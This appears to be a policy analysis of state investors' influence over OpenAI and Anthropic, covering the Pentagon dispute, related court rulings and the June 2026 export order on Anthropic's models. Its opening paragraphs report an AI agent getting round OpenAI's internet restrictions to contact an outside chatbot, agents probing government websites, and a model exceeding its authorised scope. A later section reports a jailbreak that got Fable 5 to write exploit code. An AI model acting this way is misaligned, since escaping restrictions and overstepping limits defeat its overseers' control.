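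The second pause came in September. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in training had got round OpenAI's internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and then paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could operate software tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident it had added enough safeguards.

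A few days later OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do in internal tests. The Wall Street Journal reported the decision, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

OpenAI presented the pauses as its own response to safety failures, and the Journal attributed the shelving to OpenAI's internal tests. The company also faced pressure from the American government, since a Senate inquiry into the Hugging Face attack had opened on 9 September. No state investor is publicly known to have requested or opposed any of these decisions.

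The September decisions are informative about investors in general, because OpenAI was trying to raise money at the time. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 29 September that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. This was a bad time to withdraw a model if OpenAI was afraid of disappointing investors such as MGX. Either it judged safety more important, or it expected investors to accept the delay. Investors might even have preferred the delay, since another attack could have damaged a share sale more than a late product would. In that case, MGX could have supported the pause without changing OpenAI's decision.

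### What the lack of a public record can show

How much the silence about state investors proves depends on how likely influence would have been to become public. Let *p* be the probability, before looking at the record, that a state investor influenced a decision, and *t* the probability that such influence would have come to light by now. If nothing has come to light, the revised probability is:

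*p*(1 − *t*) / (1 − *pt*)

Suppose the initial probability of influence, *p*, is 20 per cent. If influence would probably have become public (*t* = 80 per cent), silence lowers that probability to about 5 per cent. If it would probably have stayed private (*t* = 20 per cent), the probability falls only to about 17 per cent. The starting figures are illustrative, but they show why silence can be strong evidence against a written agreement and only weak evidence against a private conversation.

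Written agreements at Anthropic are relatively likely to become public. The company filed 33 exhibits with its prospectus, including contracts that revealed Google's and Amazon's terms. A comparable right for MGX to approve safety policies would probably have appeared there too, although Anthropic did not have to file agreements it considered unimportant to investors. OpenAI is still private and has published much less.

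Conversations leave fewer records, but some become public. The 2025 memo leaked within days. During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026, Reuters, citing The Information, reported that some Anthropic investors had contacted the Trump administration. If a state fund was among them, it was using its own connections in Washington over a matter that affected Anthropic's business, not changing Anthropic's policy. The report does show that some investors were willing to act outside shareholder meetings.

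The lack of public evidence is least informative about plans that executives dropped because they expected an investor to object. Someone would have to find the abandoned plan and show that executives dropped it because of concern about the investor. An internal message as candid as the 2025 memo could show this. If OpenAI lists next year, as expected, its prospectus would be more likely to reveal written rights than abandoned plans.

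## Who decides on military use

Pressure over a safety policy can stay private, but Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense over military use is unusually well documented. The government had to give a court its emails and internal memos, and Anthropic's executives gave sworn accounts of the negotiations. The department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for every lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that kill without a human decision.

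### The limits on an army's use of a model

An army that uses a commercial model faces up to four limits. The company's usage policy lists what customers may not do. The contract with the defence ministry can adopt that policy, loosen it or replace it. Engineers can train the model to refuse certain requests. The host state's law applies regardless of what the company and the ministry agree to.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how these limits applied to Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies. The usage policy allowed the Pentagon to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing the prohibitions, because it cannot see the department's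 prompts and cannot alter or shut down a model after delivering it. If an officer broke the rules, Anthropic would probably learn of it only from the press or an insider, and could then do little except complain of a breach of contract.

The commercial version of Claude has stronger safeguards, and in 2025 it refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, but the government's lawyers later cited the episode against the company.

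| Limit | Who sets it | What a foreign shareholder could do |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | The company's executives | Lobby them, or support a shareholder resolution |
| Contract | The executives and the ministry | Lobby the executives; a right to cancel major contracts would count as control under CFIUS rules |
| Refusals trained into the model | The company's engineers and executives | Lobby them; checking the result would take technical information, which can bring a CFIUS review |
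| Host state's law | Lawmakers, the government and the courts | Nothing as a shareholder, though its government can use diplomacy |

A shareholder's best chance of influence is through the usage policy, because executives can rewrite it without anyone else's consent. A new policy would not by itself change a contract the company had already signed.

### The Pentagon's demand

In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million, to supply AI to the Pentagon. The Pentagon agency that checks contractors for foreign ownership gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, so any foreign shareholders it had at the time did not keep it out of classified work.

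That autumn Anthropic and the US defence department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's platform for AI tools. The department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered his officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

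Dario Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, exchanged emails and draft clauses for three months. Amodei wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, he argued that lawmakers had not written existing law with AI in mind. An agency can already buy commercial records of people's movements, for example, but AI could let it cheaply combine them into a profile of every citizen.

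*Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that defence officials replied that the exceptions were unnecessary because both uses were already illegal. If so, accepting them would have made little practical difference to the department. Its better argument was that elected leaders and their appointees, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces operate. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department's other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department.

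Michael also said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. No commander could rely on that during an operation. But this objection applies more to the procedure for exceptions than to the two limits, which officers would know in advance.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. He said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February in a statement objecting that the government had never before applied the supply-chain label to an American company.

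### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept orders for national defence and fill them first. In October 2023, President Biden used the act's information-gathering powers to make developers of the most powerful models report their training plans and safety test results. Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Hegseth's threat went much further, because he wanted to make a company supply its product on terms it had rejected.

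Anthropic could have challenged such an order. Commerce Department rules under the act let a supplier reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. A court might therefore have had to decide whether Claude without the two restrictions counted as something Anthropic supplied. Albergotti reported on 4 March that Trump was still considering an order under the act, but by then Hegseth had chosen the supply-chain designation. Shareholders, foreign or American, could not have voted down either measure.

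### The blacklist and the lawsuits

On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. The formal letter that followed was narrower. *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) gives the company's reading, which is that the letter covered only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of work for the department.

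In his memo justifying the designation, Michael wrote that the risk had grown because Anthropic had insisted on terms stricter than the law, sought a role in approving operations, become hostile in the press, and questioned the use of its technology during active operations. None of these reasons concerned the company's foreign shareholders.

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because the department had relied on two different statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled most of them unlawful on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which violates the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. Hegseth also had no authority to order contractors to stop all business with the company.

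Lin's strongest evidence came from the government's conduct. On 4 March, two days after describing Anthropic as an unacceptable security threat, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a contract. Officials later discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos. Lin's ruling leaves the department free to choose a supplier other than Claude's maker.

The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, heard the case under the second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On 25 September it ruled two to one for the department. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the results differ because the statute in Lin's case requires a hostile motive, whereas the D.C. Circuit majority decided that the 2018 act does not. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson,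 thought that it did.

The majority found that the department could reasonably fear Anthropic would train Claude to refuse tasks the contract allowed, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Lin had found that Anthropic could not alter a model after delivery and that the department tested each new model before using it. Both findings can be true, because engineers could add a refusal before delivery. Testers would probably notice a frequent refusal but might miss one that occurred only in rare combat conditions.

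The D.C. Circuit accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but still upheld its exclusion. A company that built in a refusal of some military uses at a foreign shareholder's urging could therefore lose its defence work too, even if the shareholder meant well.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably grant it, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its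 systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but the ruling does not stop other federal agencies from using it.

### What Anthropic's investors did

GIC and MGX put money into Anthropic during the dispute, shortly before it became a crisis.

| Date in 2026 | The dispute | Anthropic's funding |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January | Hegseth orders "any lawful use" clauses | |
| 12 February | Amodei discusses military AI with the New York Times | Series G closes, with GIC and MGX among its lead investors |
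| 24 February | Hegseth issues his ultimatum | |
| 27 February | Trump and Hegseth blacklist Anthropic | |
| 26 March | Judge Lin suspends the measures | |
| 8 April | The D.C. Circuit refuses to suspend the second designation | |
| May | The D.C. Circuit hears arguments | Series H, with GIC as a co-lead and MGX as an investor |
| 19 November | The request for a rehearing is pending | Anthropic lists |

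Newspapers had covered the disagreement since January, so both funds could have known about it when they invested. By the time of the ultimatum they had already committed their money and could no longer threaten to withhold it. Their next chance to withhold money was the May round, but both bought more shares even though Anthropic had kept its two limits. They may have agreed with Anthropic, not cared, or thought the dispute hardly mattered to a company whose annualised revenue had risen from about $19 billion in early March to more than $47 billion in May.

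Private investors were more active, at least in public reports. Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026) said that Amodei had discussed the matter with Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, and that the venture capital firms Lightspeed and Iconiq were talking to other investors about possible solutions. Investors told Anthropic that they supported it but wanted a settlement, and some complained that Amodei had antagonised officials. Others used their contacts in the administration. Albergotti reported that Jassy also met Hegseth, but declined to take Anthropic's side when the subject came up. One investor said Anthropic had asked it to stay silent.

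Investors disagreed about the limits. Mathews (2026) interviewed six people who had invested in Anthropic for *Anthropic’s investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*. One said he disagreed with the company's position, while another thought Amodei had done the right thing even if it cost the company money. Six is a small sample, since the company has about 270 investors besides the largest.

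None of these reports names a state fund that spoke publicly or privately, although some of the anonymous investors could have worked for one. A group of investment firms and foundations, including the Omidyar Network, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. No state fund appears among the supporters in the filings that the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists up to 22 April.

The government pressured Anthropic through its investors. Krishna Rao, the company's finance chief, told the court that the department had contacted several companies in a major investor's portfolio about their use of Claude. He also warned that the blacklist could make it harder to raise money and could cut 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The Times of India's *Anthropic takes US government to court* quotes his declaration.

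Anthropic kept both limits despite that threat, so a fund that owned about 1 per cent of the company could hardly have made it drop them by offering another few billion dollars. Investors may have had more effect on Amodei's tone. In early March he apologised for a leaked message to staff that attacked the Pentagon and OpenAI. But he also had a legal reason to apologise, since Anthropic was about to sue and the government could use the message against the company.

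### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached an agreement for classified work on the day of the blacklist. Sam Altman said the agreement also prohibited domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and an OpenAI official told a conference that the company's red lines were the same as Anthropic's.

The department had just rejected those limits from Anthropic, so the wording in OpenAI's agreement probably differed. Altman wrote that the department already reflected the two principles "in law and policy". A contract can allow all lawful uses and still record that current law and policy forbid these two. Under such a contract, the department would keep the power to interpret the law, and might gain more freedom if the law or its policy changed. Anthropic wanted limits that would hold even if either changed. In his leaked message, Amodei called the technical safeguards in OpenAI's agreement "safety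 theater", but he was writing about a rival that had just taken his company's place.

MGX owned shares in both companies when one signed and the other refused, so its investment cannot explain why they chose differently.

### Google and Microsoft

Google's staff forced the company to change its military policy in 2018. Several thousand employees signed a letter against Project Maven, in which Google's AI helped the Pentagon analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, and for surveillance that violated international norms.

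On 4 February 2025 Google removed both pledges. Demis Hassabis, the head of its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior executive, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security. Google's rival OpenAI had already dropped its general ban on military use in January 2024, and Meta, another rival, had opened its models to American defence agencies that November. Competition and the prospect of government contracts are therefore the most likely causes. Google did not put the change to a shareholder vote, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin could have decided the result if it had.

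Microsoft, by contrast, announced on 25 September 2025 that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, saying that it did not allow mass surveillance of civilians. On 6 August The Guardian and two Israeli news organisations had reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft opened an outside review within days. Its other work for Israel continued.

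The press was probably the decisive influence. Microsoft employees had protested against the company's Israeli contracts for more than a year, and an earlier review had found no evidence that anyone had used Microsoft's technology to harm people in Gaza. The Guardian then reported new facts. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, thanked the newspaper and said its sources had information Microsoft could not get, because the company does not look at its customers' data. The protests probably made the story harder to ignore, and some shareholders had already filed a resolution on human rights. Norway's fund supported such a proposal only in December, more than two months after Microsoft acted.

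### Access for an owner, or denial to its rival

A state could also use its shares to get a model for its own armed forces or to keep one from a rival. No state fund is publicly known to have done either with a frontier AI company, but both the government and the company would have reasons to keep such a deal secret.

A shareholder that wanted military access would still need the host state's permission if the model required an export licence, as the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models showed. A state does not need shares to obtain a model whose weights have been published. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted Meta's Llama model for military intelligence. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the company could not take back a model that anyone could download.

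In September 2022 Elon Musk refused Ukraine's request to extend Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, to Crimea for a drone attack on the Russian fleet. He could refuse because he controlled the company. QIA and HUMAIN own only small stakes in SpaceX, so they would have to persuade him to deny a service to an army.

Rival states may also own shares in the same company. The Emirates and Qatar had no diplomatic relations from 2017 to 2021, and funds from both have since invested in Anthropic. If Qatar's QIA asked Anthropic not to serve the Emirati armed forces, the Emirati fund MGX could ask it to serve them, and Anthropic would have to refuse one of the two funds.

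## Export controls: the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from letting any foreign national use its two newest models without a licence, and Anthropic shut both models down for everyone. About two weeks earlier, funds from Singapore, Qatar and Abu Dhabi had put more money into the company in its $65 billion Series H. This episode is the closest there has been to a test of whether such shares secure access to models. If they do, users in those three countries should have kept access, or regained it before users in countries without shares. There is no public sign that either happened.

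### From release to shutdown in four days

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. It released Fable 5, which has strong safeguards, to the general public, and Mythos 5, which has fewer, only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and repairing flaws in software. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to the company as saying that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release.

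Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around a model's safeguards. It led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Fortune (2026) reported that a call between Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, and Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, prompted the government's response. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei told officials the jailbreak was narrow. Officials thought Anthropic was dismissing their concerns.

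The two sides also disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official said the administration had spent hours on the morning of 12 June trying to get the company to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes and did not explain the threat. The formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

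Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, signed the letter. He required a licence before any foreign national anywhere could use either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a repost of a Bloomberg story. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off Americans as well.

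| Date in 2026 | Event | Customers with Fable 5 | Customers with Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | The public, worldwide | A few Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Commerce requires a licence for foreign nationals | None | None |
| 26 June | Commerce exempts a list of "trusted partners" for Mythos 5 | None | More than 100 US institutions |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the order | None until the next day | The same US institutions |
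| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 | The public, worldwide | US organisations, with wider access under discussion |

### The legal grounds

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends privately to tell one company that it needs a licence. Just Security, a law and policy journal, notes that the department had often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The letter to Anthropic rested on two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

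One legal basis was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The other was section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which allows the department to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

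Mayer Brown thought the concern about foreign military intelligence had some factual basis, because the models reportedly had strong offensive abilities. But the regulation concerns particular countries, while the order applied to everyone outside the United States. Anthropic would have needed a licence to serve a hospital in Singapore, whose state funds owned Anthropic shares, just as it would have for a hospital in Brazil.

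The order also depended on treating the use of a model as an export. When a programmer in Doha uses Fable 5, she sends a request to a data centre and receives an answer, but never the model's weights. As Reddie (2026) explains in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, American companies usually keep the weights on servers in the United States, so foreigners can use a capability without possessing the technology behind it.

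The Commerce Department had previously treated remote use differently, stating in three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using cloud software from abroad was not an export if the provider did not transfer the technology or source code. The opinions were still on its website in June 2026. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department explicit power over remote access. Mayer Brown took the bill as a sign that the department lacked this power. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since lawmakers sometimes write a power into law just to settle a dispute over whether an agency already has it.

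It was also unclear what the department had controlled. A January 2025 rule, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce, applied to model weights, but the June letter appeared to treat the model itself as controlled technology. The statute defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick did not identify that item.

The order also relied on the long-standing "deemed export" rule, under which giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it. The rule makes sense for an engineer who learns how to build a jet engine and could take that knowledge home. It fits less well for someone who asks a model to correct a spreadsheet, because that person learns nothing about how to build the model.

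Two Democratic and two Republican members of the House of Representatives questioned the order on 18 June. In their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked whether the department had followed the statute's requirements for consulting other agencies and notifying the public. They also asked whether it had evaluated rival models against the same standard, including models whose weights anyone can download.

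Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued the government over the order on 23 June. It had built its product on Fable 5 and claimed a contractual right to use the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It argued that the order exceeded the statute. Legion dropped the case after access returned, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* describes, so no judge ruled on whether using a model remotely is an export. The Commerce Department could therefore claim again that it is.

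### Whether shareholder states got access sooner

Users in the shareholder states lost and regained Fable 5 at the same time as everyone else. tbreak's *Anthropic Just Pulled Two AI Models Worldwide* described developers in Dubai and Abu Dhabi who found their tools gone. QNA's *US-Based "Anthropic" Disables Latest AI Models to Review Digital Safety Systems* (2026), from Qatar's state news agency, reported that the models were off for all users worldwide. Anthropic restored Fable 5 globally on 1 July. This is weak evidence about whether shareholding gives a state influence, because Anthropic could not tell its users apart by nationality and so could not have kept Fable 5 running for Qataris alone.

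The exemption for Mythos 5 is more informative because the government chose who would benefit. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick's letter of 26 June lifted the licence requirement for the entities listed in an annex. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), these were more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. DW reported that Anthropic described them as organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure.

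The full list is not public, so it may include American subsidiaries of foreign companies. No report names an Emirati, Qatari or Singaporean organisation on it. The exemption also covered foreign employees of the listed institutions and of Anthropic. A Singaporean engineer at a listed American company could therefore use Mythos 5 that week, but the exemption gave the Singaporean government no access, even though two of its funds owned shares in Anthropic.

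The most visible foreign effort to regain access came from France, which is not a known shareholder. President Emmanuel Macron, who was hosting the G7 summit in Evian from 15 to 17 June, discussed options with Amodei, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026). Several delegations also raised the matter with Lutnick over dinner. *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) reported that they discussed exempting a limited number of trusted countries or companies. The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a 'trusted partners' route to America's top AI models* called the talks exploratory and said nothing had been agreed. Nine days after the summit, Lutnick also used the phrase "trusted partners", but for American institutions.

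There is no public record that GIC, Temasek, QIA or MGX, or their governments, asked for an exemption. None of their countries belongs to the G7, so their diplomats had less opportunity to be seen asking. In Singapore, a member of parliament asked how the government would secure access to frontier models against further American restrictions. The digital ministry, MDDI (2026), answered on 7 July that export controls and geopolitics would continue to affect access, so Singapore should be realistic. The ministry said Singapore would use models from several providers and that most users did not need the most advanced ones.

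The ministry did not mention the shares owned by GIC and Temasek. If it regarded them as a way to secure access, this would have been a natural time to bring them up. But it had a reason to stay quiet, because linking the funds to access would invite closer screening in Washington.

Anthropic had more freedom over an older model, Mythos Preview, which it had released to selected organisations in April. National Technology News' *Anthropic leaves select firms with Mythos access* reported that the order did not explicitly mention the preview. Some of the roughly 200 organisations in Glasswing continued to use it throughout the shutdown, according to OODA Loop's *Early Users of Anthropic Mythos Still Have Access After US Order*. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was invited to join Glasswing but then learned that it would not get access. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's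 Mythos still have access after US order* concluded that Anthropic was in effect deciding access case by case. Because the choice was partly Anthropic's, a shareholder's request could have made a difference, but nobody has published a list of who kept the preview.

The available evidence does not suggest that state shareholders got earlier access to Anthropic's models. After the preview's limited release, a Singaporean minister said that his government did not have access to Mythos and knew of no local bank that did, Tech Wire Asia reported, although Singapore's GIC had been a significant investor in Anthropic for months. Selected British organisations did have early access, according to CPO Magazine, and Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, helped examine Fable 5's safeguards before its release. Britain is not known to own any Anthropic shares, but it could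 offer a team of specialists able to find weaknesses in the model. Singapore's position may have improved on 2 June, when Anthropic announced that 150 more organisations in about 15 countries would get the preview.

The episode is limited evidence about shareholder influence. The order lasted 18 days, so a fund had little time to organise pressure. If MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, telephoned someone in Washington, the public would probably not know. No foreigners are known to have regained Mythos 5 before the order ended, except employees of Anthropic and the exempted institutions, so a small advantage for shareholder states would not have been visible. The evidence does count against a large advantage, such as an exemption for a state that had just invested billions of dollars. The sequence in which foreign Glasswing partners regained Mythos 5 after 30 June would be a better comparison,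 but Anthropic has not made it public.

### What ended the order

Lutnick attributed the withdrawal to a new assessment of the risk that the models would reach the wrong users. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) said it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Anthropic had made substantial changes in the meantime. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) said the company had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks for dangerous requests and answers. The classifier blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also interrupted more harmless programming work.

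Anthropic made the change even though it thought the danger was slight. In its own tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 found, and every model it tried could reproduce the one exploit. Anthropic wanted its product back on sale when it published those results, and the claim that government testers found its safeguards extraordinarily strong also came from the company. Officials may have had evidence they did not share. On the day of the order, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) warned that applying the same standard to every company would halt almost all new releases.

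The company also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, rapid warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this extended work already under way. Even so, within three weeks the American government, which owned no shares in Anthropic, had changed one of the company's safeguards and gained a larger role in testing before release. No state investor is publicly known to have obtained anything similar.

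Other people may have helped end the order sooner. By 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. At the G7 summit on 17 June, Macron said he expected progress on wider access in the coming weeks (Stargardter, 2026). Trump met Amodei at the summit and told Axios (2026) that he found him "nice" and "smart". There is no proof that any of this changed Lutnick's mind, and the almost daily technical talks are a simpler explanation.

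One shareholder clearly did affect Anthropic's decisions, though it was American. Trump said that "a competitor and a part owner", meaning Amazon, had reported the company. Amazon's shares carry no votes. Its influence came from its researchers, who had found the problem, and from Jassy's ability to reach the Treasury secretary by telephone. A company that owned no part of Anthropic could have done the same with the same evidence and contacts. There is no sign that Amazon asked for export controls. A foreign shareholder such as MGX or GIC might get the American government to act against Anthropic if it had a credible security complaint, but it could not control what the government then did.

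### Later models and guarantees of access

The Commerce Department withdrew the order, but the government continued to take part in decisions about who could use new models. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a short list of partners that it had shared with the government, at the government's request. Mayer Brown quoted the company as calling this a short-term step, and Axios reported that it had described the government's reviews as unsustainable. After 30 June, when Anthropic no longer needed a licence, it was still consulting officials about which foreign and American partners should get Mythos 5.

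An executive order of 2 June had already called for a voluntary process to assess models before release. An official said the framework for this was complete by 1 August, but the White House would not disclose its contents or name the companies that had agreed to it. On 7 August the American non-profit Protect Democracy asked for both in its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026). It also requested records about Gold Eagle, a voluntary scheme launched in July, without new legislation, to coordinate fixes for software vulnerabilities. The group worried that donations to Trump's political causes might affect which companies officials favoured.

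Secret lists of approved users make it harder to find out whether shareholders get special treatment. Suppose OpenAI proposed an Emirati bank as an early partner for its next model and the government agreed. Outsiders would probably not see the list or the reasons, so they could not tell whether MGX's shares, the data-centre campus or the bank's own security record had helped it win approval.

The government's known objections concern China. Semafor reported that officials worried about Anthropic giving Mythos to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. South Korea is an American ally, so an alliance alone was not enough to reassure them. By that standard, G42's former dealings with Huawei could hurt Abu Dhabi's chances more than MGX's shares would help them.

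Washington has other ways to regulate access. Mayer Brown suggested that the Commerce Department could publish technical thresholds for models of concern, so companies would know in advance when they needed a licence. The Remote Access Security Act, still pending at the end of June, would give the government a firmer legal basis for controlling remote use. For friendly states, the administration already had a programme that packages American chips, models and software for export. Participants get faster licence reviews, according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026). Faster reviews are useful only while the government is willing to approve exports, and the order against Anthropic came less than a year after Trump created the programme.

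No foreign state is publicly known to have obtained a guarantee of access. *Sovereign by necessity*, a paper by two University of Surrey researchers (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), still listed negotiated guarantees as a proposal in August. They argue that the producing state can withdraw access within days, even from allies, and that few countries can afford to train their own frontier models. A guarantee would therefore have to come from the American government. Anthropic could promise MGX that Emirati hospitals would always have its latest model, but the promise would not bind the Commerce Department. Lutnick exempted the trusted partners but reserved the right to change the list of them at any time.

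Woodward and Rogoyski consider models with public weights the most practical short-term alternative, since no government can switch off a copy that someone has already downloaded. These models are less capable. In July, British and American government testers ran Kimi K3, a Chinese model of this kind, through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. The testers had turned off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would see a smaller difference. A state that mainly wants to protect its hospitals and banks from an abrupt shutdown would get more security from a weaker model on its own computers than from a 1 per cent stake in Anthropic.

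## Nationalisation, government stakes and the legal protection of foreign shareholders in the United States

The June 2026 export order restricted what Anthropic could sell but did not change its ownership. The American government can also take stakes in companies. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* counted 43 deals for shares or warrants (rights to buy shares later at a set price) between the start of Donald Trump's second term and late October 2026, at a cost of about $30 billion. None is publicly known to involve a frontier AI company.

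Nationalisation can happen all at once, or through a series of smaller steps that each give the government more control.

| Step | Nearest example | What the government gets | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority stake | Intel, August 2025 | About 10% of the shares, with limits on how it votes | In force |
| Minority stake in an AI company | OpenAI's reported offer, July 2026 | 5%; voting terms unknown | No public agreement |
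| Golden share | U.S. Steel, June 2025 | One director and several vetoes, but no profits | In force |
| Half ownership by law | Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, June 2026 | 50% of every class of shares, with votes and board seats | Not passed |
| Seizure | American steel mills, April 1952 | Control of the business | The Supreme Court ruled it unlawful |

### Intel and U.S. Steel

In August 2025 Trump called on Lip-Bu Tan, chief executive of the chipmaker Intel, to resign over past ties to China. Days later Trump suggested that Intel give the government a tenth of the company, and Tan agreed, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. In return, Intel received $8.9 billion from two federal programmes that had already promised it money.

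Intel described the US government's stake as passive, with no board seat and no special right to information. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had said the government would hold non-voting shares, according to Value the Markets' *Trump says Intel agreed to give US a stake in its company*. But Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) shows that they are ordinary voting shares, and that the Commerce Department must normally vote them as Intel's board recommends. The department can vote as it likes on a proposal that would breach the agreement or seriously damage Intel's relationship with the government. This arrangement strengthens Intel's management against other shareholders, and Intel warned those shareholders that the arrangement would reduce their influence.

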